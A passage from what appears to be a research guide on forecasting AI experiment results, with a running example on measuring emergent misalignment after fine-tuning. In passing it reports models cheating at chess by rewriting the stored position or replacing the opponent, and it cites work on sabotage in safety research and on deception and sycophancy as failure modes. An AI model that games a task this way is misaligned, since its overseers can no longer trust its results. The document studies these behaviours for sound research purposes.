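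However, their answers to a hypothetical question are hard to reconcile with their first estimates. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in 2026 in which 25% of the AI-assisted group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Given that result, their median risk estimate was 0.7%. Yet before the trial's results came out, the typical forecaster had expected a 27% success rate with AI and put the risk at 0.3%. Part of the difference may be because nearly all of the success in the imagined result was due to AI. The forecasters also may not have connected their trial forecasts to their risk estimates until someone asked them to.

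The risk estimates were also closer together in the second survey. By then, the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, so the trial may not account for all of the change.

Research groups could usefully add this to an ordinary forecast. If everyone agrees beforehand that even a dramatic result would barely change their view, the experiment may not be worth running to inform that view.

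### What researchers say about their own foresight

Two researchers have described how well they could predict their own results, though without a written record of their forecasts. One works at Palisade Research, a group that tests whether AI models will cheat or resist being shut down. A critic suggested that anyone could guess Palisade's findings from its views about AI risk.

In one experiment, models played chess against a very strong program, and some of them rewrote the file that stored the position. The researcher had expected models to do this if they had the chance and no other way to win, but couldn't predict which models would do it, and the rates differed a lot. Some models also found methods the researcher hadn't thought of, such as trying to replace the opponent or using their own copy of a chess program to choose moves. The researcher wrote that none of this seemed surprising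 in retrospect, "but I didn't predict it".

This fits the other cases. The two readers predicted roughly how the mouse would behave but gave very different probabilities for the details. A group may conclude that its researchers are excellent forecasters if it asks them only whether some model will cheat, but poor ones if it asks them to rank ten models by how often they cheat.

The other researcher reviewed a list of past AI papers and found only two whose results had been predictable from the first algorithm tried. One was meant to communicate an idea, and the other to provide a baseline for later work. More often, the basic idea survived but the first algorithm failed, and it took many experiments to find out why.

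In one project, some results didn't match what the researcher expected. When the researcher presented them to colleagues, many thought for a while and then explained why the results were exactly what one should expect. The researcher wasn't convinced, kept looking, and found that the results were wrong because the method was very noisy in that setting. Once the researcher fixed the method, the results matched the original expectation.

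The same researcher argued that the results in finished machine-learning papers look predictable because readers get two large hints. They know the method probably worked, since otherwise there would be no paper, and the introduction prepares them for the result. For example, if a team hoped its algorithm would score higher in a game, but it only learned faster, the introduction will be about the importance of learning fast.

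The first hint alone can help a forecaster a lot. Suppose that 30% of new methods work, and that researchers publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Out of 100 projects, they will publish 27 successes and 7 failures. A reader who always predicts success will be right for 79% of published papers, but for only 30% of new projects. TurnTrout tried to remove this hint by promising to publish the maze results whether or not they were impressive.

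### Which cases people remember

The surprising cases are overrepresented for a different reason. The emergent misalignment team surveyed researchers because it already had a striking result. Teams are unlikely to run a survey just to show that a dull result was expected. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute collected their forecasts before the forecasters could know the results, so surprise can't explain why those forecasts exist, though it may well explain why people still talk about them.

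Suppose alignment researchers correctly predict the results of 80 out of 100 experiments. If they publish half of the 20 surprising results and one in 20 of the rest, the published record will contain 10 wrong predictions and four correct ones. The researchers will seem to be wrong 71% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

The published papers and surveys therefore mislead in opposite directions, and four cases can't show which effect is larger. To find out, someone would need to collect forecasts for a series of alignment experiments before knowing any of the results. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far, apart from tests on pairs of research ideas, which the next section covers. Researchers in that study, including whoever ran each experiment, answered questions in advance about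 six safety experiments and got about 40% of the answers fully right.

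## Researchers and language models compared on machine-learning experiments

Few researchers have recorded forecasts of AI experiments, so a research group may want to use a language model as a second forecaster or as a standard its researchers should beat. Current models forecast the results of many machine-learning experiments better than chance, and they do much better when they can read records of earlier experiments. But direct comparisons with researchers are rare, and the models do badly on alignment questions without help.

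### Picking the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of researchers and language models. In its task, a forecaster reads descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways to get past a model's safety training, and predicts which will win on more benchmarks. The pairs and their results came from conference papers that had tested both methods.

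Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for searching older papers, and tested it on 1,585 new pairs. Each test pair included at least one method published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. The system picked the right method 77% of the time.

For the comparison with people, they chose 45 pairs from research on language processing, covering five topics, including alignment. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each topic, about two-thirds of whom had published on the topic they judged. Researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair.

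| Forecaster | Right, out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned system | 29 | 64.4% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |

The majority vote was no better than a coin toss, even though the researchers were judging work in their own fields. The second row overstates their accuracy, because Wen and colleagues used the same 45 pairs to find out who was best. However, the system beat the majority vote by only seven pairs, which could be due to chance in a sample this small.

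Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of the test pairs, and other leading models of the time did little better. The models were scored more strictly than the researchers. Each model answered every question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and was marked wrong if its answer changed. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so 52% may reflect a little skill.

A system could also do well on published papers just by spotting which method is new, since papers usually report that their new method won. Wen and colleagues removed dates from the descriptions and found that their system was about as accurate when the older method had won as when the newer one had. The system also got 21 of 33 comparisons from unpublished projects right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

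Researchers may still have an advantage in knowing which results they can predict. *SciPredict* (2026) compared models and experts on experiments in the natural sciences, and found that models were right between 14% and 26% of the time and experts about 20%. But the experts were right on 80% of the questions they rated as most predictable and on only 5% of those they rated as impossible to predict. The models' ratings of predictability did not track their accuracy in this way. A research group could therefore learn something from an expert who is no more accurate overall than a model, as long as it also asks the expert how predictable the result is.

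### Predicting how much an idea will help

A team that knows which of two ideas is better still can't tell whether either is worth running. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models to predict the size of the change.

Bansal and colleagues started with middling solutions to eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. The tasks included detecting toxic comments and identifying dog breeds. Three language models proposed changes to these solutions, wrote the code and trained the resulting systems. For half of the 288 ideas, the models were told to find a plausible change that would make the score worse, so that the set would include plenty of failures. The five forecasting models then read each idea and its code, and predicted the new score. The analysis covered the 269 ideas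 with usable results, and expressed each change in score as a multiple of the standard deviation of score changes on the same task.

| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction | √R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.62 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.42 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.36 |

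R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. It is 1 if the predictions and results lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation. An R² of 0.49 means the predictions account for about half of the variation in the results.

The slope is how much the predicted change rises when the actual change rises by one unit. With a slope of 0.61, an idea that improved the score by 2 standard deviations had a predicted improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations. Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes.

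But scaling the predictions up would make them worse. The published slope comes from regressing predictions on actual changes, which nobody knows when choosing what to run. Regressing actual changes on predictions gives a different slope, equal to R² divided by the published one. For Opus 5.5, this is 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80, so when it predicted an improvement of 2 standard deviations, the actual improvement would have averaged about 1.6. For the other models, the slope is between 0.62 and 0.72. Both kinds of slope are below 1 because the predictions are noisy, which makes the largest actual changes partly unexpected and the largest predicted changes partly wrong. Like human forecasts of treatment effects, these predictions need to be scaled down, though by less than half.

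The last column of the table gives the share of the possible gain over a random pick that a team would capture by running the idea the model ranks highest. Suppose the team has ten ideas and their gains follow a bell curve. The best idea will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.70 (the square root of 0.49) with the results, the top-ranked idea can be expected to be 0.70 × 1.54, or 1.08, standard deviations above the average, which is 70% of the possible gain.

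Both gains are relative to the average idea. If the average idea lowers the score by 1.2 standard deviations, the team's top-ranked idea will probably lower it slightly too. The rule also assumes that changes in score follow a bell curve, but most of the real changes were close to zero and a few were very large. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, which would mean capturing about 97% and 62% of the gain, respectively.

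A real team may do worse than these figures suggest, because it chooses among ideas that all look promising, and a set in which half the ideas are meant to fail is probably easier to sort. By the rates Bansal and colleagues report, always predicting a worse score would have been right about 57% of the time, and always predicting the direction intended by the model that proposed the idea would have been right about 74% of the time, compared with the 82% reported for direction.

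Unlike the researchers in earlier sections, the models had no apparent stake in the results. Bansal and colleagues tested whether a model forecast better results for its own ideas than other models did. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.08. A model is therefore a promising check on a researcher's forecast for her own method, provided that her description of the method doesn't bias the model's forecast.

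These experiments were all small, with training runs of at most 15 minutes, and tested each idea only once. Some of the models' apparent errors will therefore be due to random variation in training. The study also had no human forecasters.

### Models and experts choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asks human experts and language models to choose experiments rather than forecast their results. It has eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model decides what to try and interprets the results, while the same coding agent does the programming for everyone. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

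Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They compared how much computing time a model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

The experts were better at judging whether a result was more than noise. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Forecasters also need to know how noisy a score is to give a sensible range for it.

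A separate part of the study tested forecasting, but only with models. The models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test after reading each experiment's description and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores in that attempt, and compared the models with two simple rules.

| Prediction | Average scaled error |
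|---|---|
| Same as the last score | 0.608 |
| Same as the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Perfect forecast of the average result | 0.211 |

The bottom row isn't zero because repeating an experiment gives a different score each time. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this minimum error by running 24 experiments nine times each. The best models closed about half of the gap between the top and bottom rows, which implies an error of about 0.41. The better of the two simple rules closed only 12% of the gap.

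A research group can use the same rules as baselines for its own forecasters. If a researcher's forecasts are no more accurate than assuming the next score will match the last one, they add nothing to the group's log.

In another variation, Opus 5.0 had to keep working while its experiments ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what would make it stop an experiment. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, but the margin of error runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. This version also searched the literature more widely, so any improvement may not have come from the predictions.

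### What records of earlier experiments add

Bansal's forecasters knew the current score but had no log of earlier results. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a log helps. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine research setups, covering the training of small language models, later training in mathematics and coding, and ways to run a model faster. Each experiment changed a standard recipe, and the forecaster had to predict the gain.

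In five of the setups, they compared Claude Opus 5's predictions with and without access to records of other experiments in the same setup. They also used the records to make predictions with two simple statistical methods. Nearest neighbours predicts from the results of the most similar past experiments, and ridge regression fits a formula to all the past results.

| Forecaster | Average correlation between predicted and true rankings |
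|---|---|
| Opus 5 without records | 0.51 |
| Nearest neighbours with records | 0.56 |
| Ridge regression with records | 0.60 |
| Opus 5 with records | 0.77 |

Both simple methods beat Opus 5 when it did not have the records, but Opus 5 used the records better than they did once it had them.

Records also mattered more than the choice of model. When Wang and colleagues tested 13 models in one setup, the weakest model with records scored 0.64, slightly above the 0.62 scored by the strongest model without them. Raising Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning effort increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, but with records it reached 0.89 even at the lowest effort.

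Large amounts of data aren't necessary. In the setup for training a model to code, 34 past experiments raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. Records from other setups helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five setups for the initial training of a language model.

The simple methods did poorly with records from other setups because they did not account for differences between setups. In one case, a change related to a training algorithm called Muon had mostly helped in other setups, so the nearest-neighbours method predicted an improvement. But the new setup already used Muon, and the change made results worse. Opus 5, given no records, predicted almost exactly how much worse.

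These results suggest that comparing a researcher with a model would be fairer if both were given the same log of past experiments, including failed ones, before forecasting. A researcher who has worked on one training setup for a year remembers many of its past results, but a model given only a short proposal has no access to them.

### Forecasting misalignment

AlignmentForecastBench, from *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is the closest test to the forecasts an alignment team needs. Forecasters predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure mode more common. The benchmark has over 5,000 of these questions, drawn from combinations of 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

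To settle the questions, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, before and after training. Each multiple-choice question has exactly one misaligned answer. A failure mode counts as having emerged if the model picks misaligned answers more often after fine-tuning, and the increase meets two conditions:

- it is statistically significant
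- it is larger than the shift that the same model shows after fine-tuning on harmless data.

The second condition is there because almost any fine-tuning changes a model's answers slightly. With 200 questions, even a shift of half a percentage point can be significant.

The final test covered 426 cases, all involving the five most capable models and datasets that no forecaster had trained on. The failure mode emerged in about 22% of them. Leading models that read only the question and a sample of the data did poorly. For a pair of cases, one with the failure mode and one without, they had between a 48% and a 65% chance of giving the higher probability to the case with it. For models forecasting their own behaviour, the chance was 45%.

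Chen and colleagues did much better by breaking the question into four measurements:

- how often the failure mode had emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the data push a model towards that failure mode
- how strongly the data push it towards any kind of misbehaviour
- how often the model gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

A language model inspects the dataset to produce the second and third measurements. A simple statistical formula, fitted to results from weaker models, then combines all four measurements into a probability.

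| Forecaster | Chance of ranking a pair correctly | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 22% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 68% | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the four measurements | 79% | 0.206 |
| Formula with the four measurements | 80% | 0.134 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that it scored worse than a constant forecast of 22%. A group could therefore improve a model's forecasts by correcting its probabilities against past outcomes. The formula relied mostly on the data's general push towards misbehaviour, which fits the emergent misalignment result.

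Multiple-choice answers are only a proxy for how a model behaves in real use. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious training examples, models usually chose fewer misaligned answers on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. The datasets were also small, with about 1,000 examples each. All the forecasters were automated, so nobody knows whether alignment researchers would beat a Brier score of 0.134.

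The researcher with the honesty method wants to know whether training will make deception less common, which is a slightly different question. The same approach could still work if she has enough past training runs to fit the formula.

### Guessing which experiments come next

An experiment posted in August 2026 tested how well language models plan alignment experiments. A researcher took four recent alignment papers, hid every claim in each except the main one, and asked seven models what experiments should come next. Each model could make up to 64 proposals per paper, and another model judged whether any of them matched the hidden experiments. A proposal counted as a match even if it predicted the opposite result, so the scores don't measure whether a model can forecast outcomes.

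Together, the models proposed all eight hidden experiments from one paper, but only two of seven from another, which was about misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains certain cues. The five they missed concerned a training technique that the paper's main claim didn't mention. Larger models had no clear advantage, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Claude Fable 5 on all four papers.

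A commenter doubted that most papers consist of a main finding followed by a predictable set of checks. Researchers could reasonably go in several directions from the same starting point, so a model that proposes a different experiment may have planned just as well. The commenter also worried that there were too few papers and samples, and that the instructions might not have brought out the models' full ability. The researcher had partly conceded the point about directions and described some of the unmatched proposals as interesting extensions.

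### Social science forecasts and memorised results

Models have a longer record in social science. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate people's answers in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people, but systematically overestimated the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, says the predicted effects were about twice the real ones, and that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. This is a better reason to use both than a comparison of their accuracy, because a model can add information even when it isn't more accurate than people.

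Newer models seem to exaggerate less. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models read the plans for economics studies and forecast the effects. GPT-6 Astra had an average squared error of 0.021 on 862 effects from papers released since May 2026. The error would have been 0.035 if it had always predicted the average effect in the other papers, and 0.040 if it had always predicted no effect, a method that beat behavioural scientists in three of Bowen's studies. The slope relating Astra's forecasts to the results was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the forecasts were the right size on average. The models' 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time.

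A model can appear to forecast well because it has already read the answer. Suppose it remembers the results of 30% of the experiments in a test and is right on 55% of the rest:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.685

It will seem to be right 69% of the time, but on new experiments it will be right only 55% of the time.

The best protection is to use results that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that the correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's cutoff. Vivalt used only papers whose findings first appeared after the models' cutoffs, and gave the models no web access. She also asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none from these papers, but some from papers she had excluded because their findings had been disclosed earlier.

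A model's own report of whether it recognizes a paper isn't reliable enough by itself. In the August experiment, two models reported recognizing a paper published after their training data ended. When a commenter pointed this out, the researcher asked models to name each paper's authors from its title. Several models named four of one paper's five authors, but those four had also worked on the original emergent misalignment paper, so the models could have guessed. The commenter suggested asking for details of the findings instead, and comparing the answers with those of an older model trained before the paper came out.

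*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a numerical check for memorisation. A model gets a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and has to state the published effect size. If its answer is within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure, the study counts as possibly memorised. This rule can also flag skilful forecasts. In Vivalt's study, half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of results it shouldn't have had access to, so the rule would flag nearly half of them.

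If a group asks a model to forecast an experiment the group hasn't run yet, the model can't have memorised the result. But if the group uses its past experiments to test the model's accuracy, the published results may be in the model's training data, and the unpublished ones may be in files the model can open.

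## How to write the questions and collect the forecasts

A group can score a forecast only if everyone agrees afterwards on what happened. Several forecasts of the maze experiment were hard to score because the questions were open to interpretation. Most of the work to prevent this happens before the experiment starts. Questions about misalignment need particular care because the measured rate depends on details that are easy to leave out of the question.

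### Start from a decision

Suppose the honesty team's new training data contain many conversations in which an assistant lies and then admits it. One member worries that fine-tuning on them will cause emergent misalignment. If it does, the team will spend a week filtering the data before training a larger model; otherwise, it will train the larger model straight away.

An experiment's result is a good subject for a forecast if it will change what the team does next. A quick way to test a proposed question is to write down what the team would do after each answer. If the action is the same for both answers, the team can usually pick a better question.

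The worried member's draft question is "Will more than 5% of coherent answers be judged misaligned after fine-tuning?" Two people could run the same experiment and reach different answers to this question, even though it looks precise.

### How the measured rate moves

To measure emergent misalignment, researchers usually ask the fine-tuned model a few open-ended questions, each many times. A second language model, called the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

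Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, used this method on two harmless but odd datasets. One contained unpopular tastes in art and music, and the other contained ordinary, correct answers that mentioned things like manure or stool samples. Llama 3.1 8B gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.9%) after fine-tuning on the first dataset, and 47 out of 1,039 (4.5%) after fine-tuning on the second.

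The draft question would get a "yes" for the first dataset and a "no" for the second, although chance could easily explain a gap of 1.4 percentage points. The word "coherent" also affects the result. As a share of all 1,200 answers from each model, the rates are 4.5% and 3.9%, so both datasets would get a "no".

Gupta and colleagues then scored the same answers in other ways.

| Judge and rule | Unpopular tastes | Manure and stool samples |
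|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, score below 30 | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, score of 30 or below | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, average score below 30 | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, score below 30 | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, score of 30 or below | 12.9% | 7.2% |

Many answers scored exactly 30, so including that score more than doubled the first judge's rates. The "average score" in the third row weights each possible score by the probability the judge gives it. This average is rarely exactly 30, so whether 30 is included hardly matters. Gupta and colleagues recommend using it, but they couldn't do so with GPT-5 mini because OpenAI doesn't release that model's probabilities.

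Saying "we will use the standard method" doesn't solve the problem, because papers apply it differently. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts answers with a coherence score above 50, while *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) requires at least 70. The instructions to the judge also vary. Gupta and colleagues told it they were worried that the model might be harmful, while *Semantic Containment* only asked for a rating. Both cite the same 2025 paper for their method.

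The evaluation prompts can matter more than the judge. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested 12 combinations of model and training data on 822 prompts. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each prompt was from the training data. More distant prompts drew less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. In another test, they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, and the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average.

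A small set of prompts can also miss a change altogether. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions that most studies use. A larger set of prompts showed that the same models had become more prone to stereotyping.

A difference in length between sets of training answers can also distort the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, researchers fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

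Finally, the judge makes mistakes. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), people checked 320 answers without knowing which condition each came from. The judge missed 15% of the answers the people called misaligned and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. At that rate of false flags, a model that never misbehaved would still have a measured misalignment rate of 1.1%, more than a fifth of a 5% threshold.

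### A better version of the question

The team could replace the draft with this:

> We will fine-tune Qwen3 8B on the new data, and separately on control data with the same prompts but honest answers of similar length, using three random seeds for each. Each model will answer the 60 attached questions 20 times. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B will score the answers using the attached instructions. An answer is misaligned if its average coherence score is above 50 and its average alignment score is below 30. Will the misaligned share of coherent answers be at least 10 percentage points higher with the new data than with the control data, by both judges' scores?

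The control accounts for the small shifts that almost any fine-tuning causes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* paired most of its harmful datasets with controls of this kind, and the controls caused almost no misalignment on average. A model fine-tuned on secure code was the one clear exception, so a team shouldn't assume that its control will score zero.

With a 10-point margin, the two harmless datasets would both get a "no" from either of Gupta and colleagues' judges, even against a control with no misaligned answers. Their highest rate was 8.0% when a score of exactly 30 didn't count as misaligned. If it had counted, GPT-5 mini's 12.9% could have produced a "yes", so the question also has to specify whether a score of exactly 30 counts.

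Comparing two models is safer than relying on one absolute rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* ranked eight models by how much fine-tuning had affected them, then repeated the ranking with 15 combinations of cutoffs. No model moved by more than one place. The choice of prompts mattered more. For 21% of dataset pairs, the usual eight questions and the benchmark's own larger set gave different results about which dataset was worse. The team therefore uses 60 varied questions, none of them close to the training data.

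Requiring both judges to agree guards against errors that only one makes, but not against errors they share. The two judges in the question come from the same benchmark, where they agreed with each other at 0.80 and each agreed with a human at only about 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human sample included extra difficult cases, which explains some of the gap.

The team should also say what would void the question. Fine-tuning can make a model's answers incoherent, and Qwen3 8B's share of coherent answers fell by 27 percentage points on average in that benchmark. The team might void the question if fewer than half of the answers are coherent, or if it hasn't run the experiment by a set date. Voided questions should stay in the log with the reason, so that a researcher can't quietly drop her failures.

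### Ask for a probability and a range

Even the better question would count a difference of 9.9 points as a "no" and one of 10.1 as a "yes", so each forecaster should estimate the size of the difference as well as the probability of a "yes". A forecaster might say 35% for "yes", with a best guess of 7 points and an 80% range from 0 to 18.

Forecasters should give a range before their best guess. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes a procedure in which participants give a lower bound, an upper bound and then a best estimate, to reduce overconfidence. The evidence that this order helps is mixed, but using it takes no extra effort.

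Some procedures also ask for a range around the probability, such as "35%, but somewhere between 20% and 50%". A group can skip this. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) note in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* that such bounds have no clear meaning for a one-off event. No result could show that the range was too narrow, whereas a forecast that the measured difference will be between 0 and 18 points can be checked against the result.

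### Show reference values

Forecasters who don't know what rates are normal will mostly be guessing at the scale, so a one-page briefing should describe the experiment, any pilot results and a few comparable cases. For this question, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* provides average rates on the usual eight questions: 18% after training on incorrect financial advice, 17% after flattery, 8% after made-up facts and 0% after insecure code. The briefing should also give the rates for the two harmless datasets and explain that the judges and models differed.

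Such numbers might pull everyone's forecasts towards them. DellaVigna and colleagues tested a version of this in their 2020 pilot. They collected 772 forecasts from 106 people about three field experiments in Mozambique, Rwanda and Burkina Faso, and randomly varied four features of the survey.

| Feature | Average forecast, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Worked example used an effect of 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.16 or 0.17 |
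| Answers in raw units or standard deviations | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Typed answers or a slider | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Slider limits of ±0.5 or ±1.0 | 0.12 or 0.21 |

Only the slider limits made a clear difference. Only one person chose the narrow slider's maximum, so the difference didn't come just from cutting off high answers. People may have taken the limits as a hint about plausible effects, or the limits may have anchored them. The worked example had no such influence, but it only explained the units. Real results from similar experiments might influence forecasts more, but they also contain information that forecasters should use.

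Typed answers avoid the slider problem, though they varied more from person to person. A group that prefers sliders should use the same limits in every experiment, or its forecasts won't be comparable.

DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that 15 to 30 forecasters are enough for similar projects. Their advice is about measuring the average opinion precisely. On the question about HIV testing in Mozambique, individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.18, so the margin of error on the average is about 0.09 with 15 people and about 0.06 with 30. A team that wants to report what the field expected needs about that many forecasters, but about five are enough for a decent forecast.

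### Who should forecast

Averaging forecasts from five people on the same team usually improves accuracy less than averaging forecasts from five independent people. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* points out that advice from closely related sources is unlikely to improve accuracy. Suppose each forecaster is typically off by 20 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, averaging five forecasts cuts the typical error to about 9 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, because everyone has read the same papers and sat in the same meetings, the typical error falls only to about 16 points. Averaging just two independent forecasts would cut it to about 14.

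The researcher running the study should always forecast, because the group most needs to check her record. The other forecasters should differ from her in what they know and what they hope for. A colleague who works on a rival research agenda will think of reasons the experiment might not turn out as she expects. An outsider has less at stake, but needs a good briefing.

A language model is a cheap extra forecaster. It should get the same briefing and log of past experiments as the other forecasters, and someone other than the researcher should write its instructions. The log should record which model answered and the instructions it was given.

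### Collect private answers, discuss, then collect them again

The repliCATS team in SCORE used a procedure called the IDEA protocol. Its four steps are:

1. **Investigate.** Each person reads the material alone and gives a private forecast with reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The group sees everyone's forecasts and reasons, and talks through the differences.
3. **Estimate.** Each person gives a second private forecast.
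4. **Aggregate.** The organizer combines the second forecasts with a formula.

Having people answer privately first keeps the most senior person from setting the number for everyone else. In the discussion, they can share facts, such as a pilot run that only one of them has seen, and consider reasons for the opposite result. If they find that they read the question differently, the organizer can fix the wording before the second round. Anyone who still disagrees with the group can keep their forecast.

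*Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) tested the protocol on 25 findings with five groups of five people. Their combined forecasts were right 84% of the time. That probably overstates the protocol's accuracy, because the replication results were already public and some participants may have known them. The protocol was less accurate in the later SCORE test.

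A survey collects people's first private answers, with no discussion afterwards. It suits routine experiments and is often the only practical way to reach outsiders. A group discussion is worth the extra time when much depends on the decision and people know different things. Fraser and colleagues typically use groups of four to seven people with a facilitator. People in distant time zones can exchange written comments over several days, though this produces less discussion.

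A prediction market needs many people who keep trading. In a market of six colleagues, one confident person can set the price. Markets make sense for a large organization whose experiment will run for weeks and produce news along the way. A small team loses little by using a survey instead.

### Combine the forecasts

Suppose that in the second round the forecasters give these probabilities that the difference will be at least 10 points. The third column shows each forecaster's average Brier score on earlier questions.

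| Forecaster | Probability | Past Brier score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who designed the method | 10% | 0.25 | 4 |
| Teammate | 20% | 0.20 | 5 |
| Colleague on a rival agenda | 60% | 0.125 | 8 |
| Outsider | 30% | 0.20 | 5 |
| Language model | 25% | 0.20 | 5 |

The weights are 1 divided by the past score, so a forecaster with half the score counts twice as much. The three usual ways of combining the forecasts then give:

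| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Mean | 29% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Weighted by record | 33% | 0.45 | 0.11 |

All three amount to "probably not", and the choice between them matters much less than whether the team asked the colleague on the rival agenda. If that colleague had said 95%, the mean would have risen to 36% and the median would have stayed at 25%. The median therefore limits the effect of typing errors and wild guesses, but also of a lone forecaster who knows something the others don't.

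A short track record is mostly noise, so it is a poor basis for weighting people's forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% every time has an expected Brier score of 0.21, but over 20 questions luck will typically move her average score by about 0.04 in either direction. That is nearly as large as the gap between the researcher and her teammate. Hanea and colleagues note that scoring people reliably takes many more questions for probabilities than for numerical estimates, so a group can start weighting the numerical estimates sooner.

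Hanea and colleagues compared many formulas for combining forecasts. Some used signs of good forecasting, such as how much a person engages with the task, in place of a track record. Most of the formulas beat the plain mean and median, but most were about as accurate as one another. According to *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, simple averaging works well when forecasters are equally skilled.

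A new group should combine its members' forecasts by using the mean for probabilities and the median for numerical estimates, where one misplaced decimal point can badly distort the mean. It should choose the method before it knows the result, and keep every individual forecast so that it can test other methods later.

### Store the forecasts and settle the question

The organizer should save the exact question, both rounds of forecasts and the reasons for them before training starts, because a researcher who forecasts during training may already have seen early results. The file also needs a date that the team can't change later. The organizer could, for example, submit the file to a public registry or send a copy to a colleague in another group.

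Someone without a stake in the result should settle the question. For the honesty team, that excludes both the researcher who designed the method and the member who raised the worry. That person runs the scoring code that the team attached to the question and applies the rule as written, even if everyone now thinks a different rule would have been better. The team can improve the rule for the next question.

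The settler should also read about 100 of the answers without knowing which model produced them. The team needs to decide beforehand what happens if the settler disagrees with the judges. For example, the team might void the question if they disagree on more than 20 of the 100 answers.

### What it costs and what to exempt

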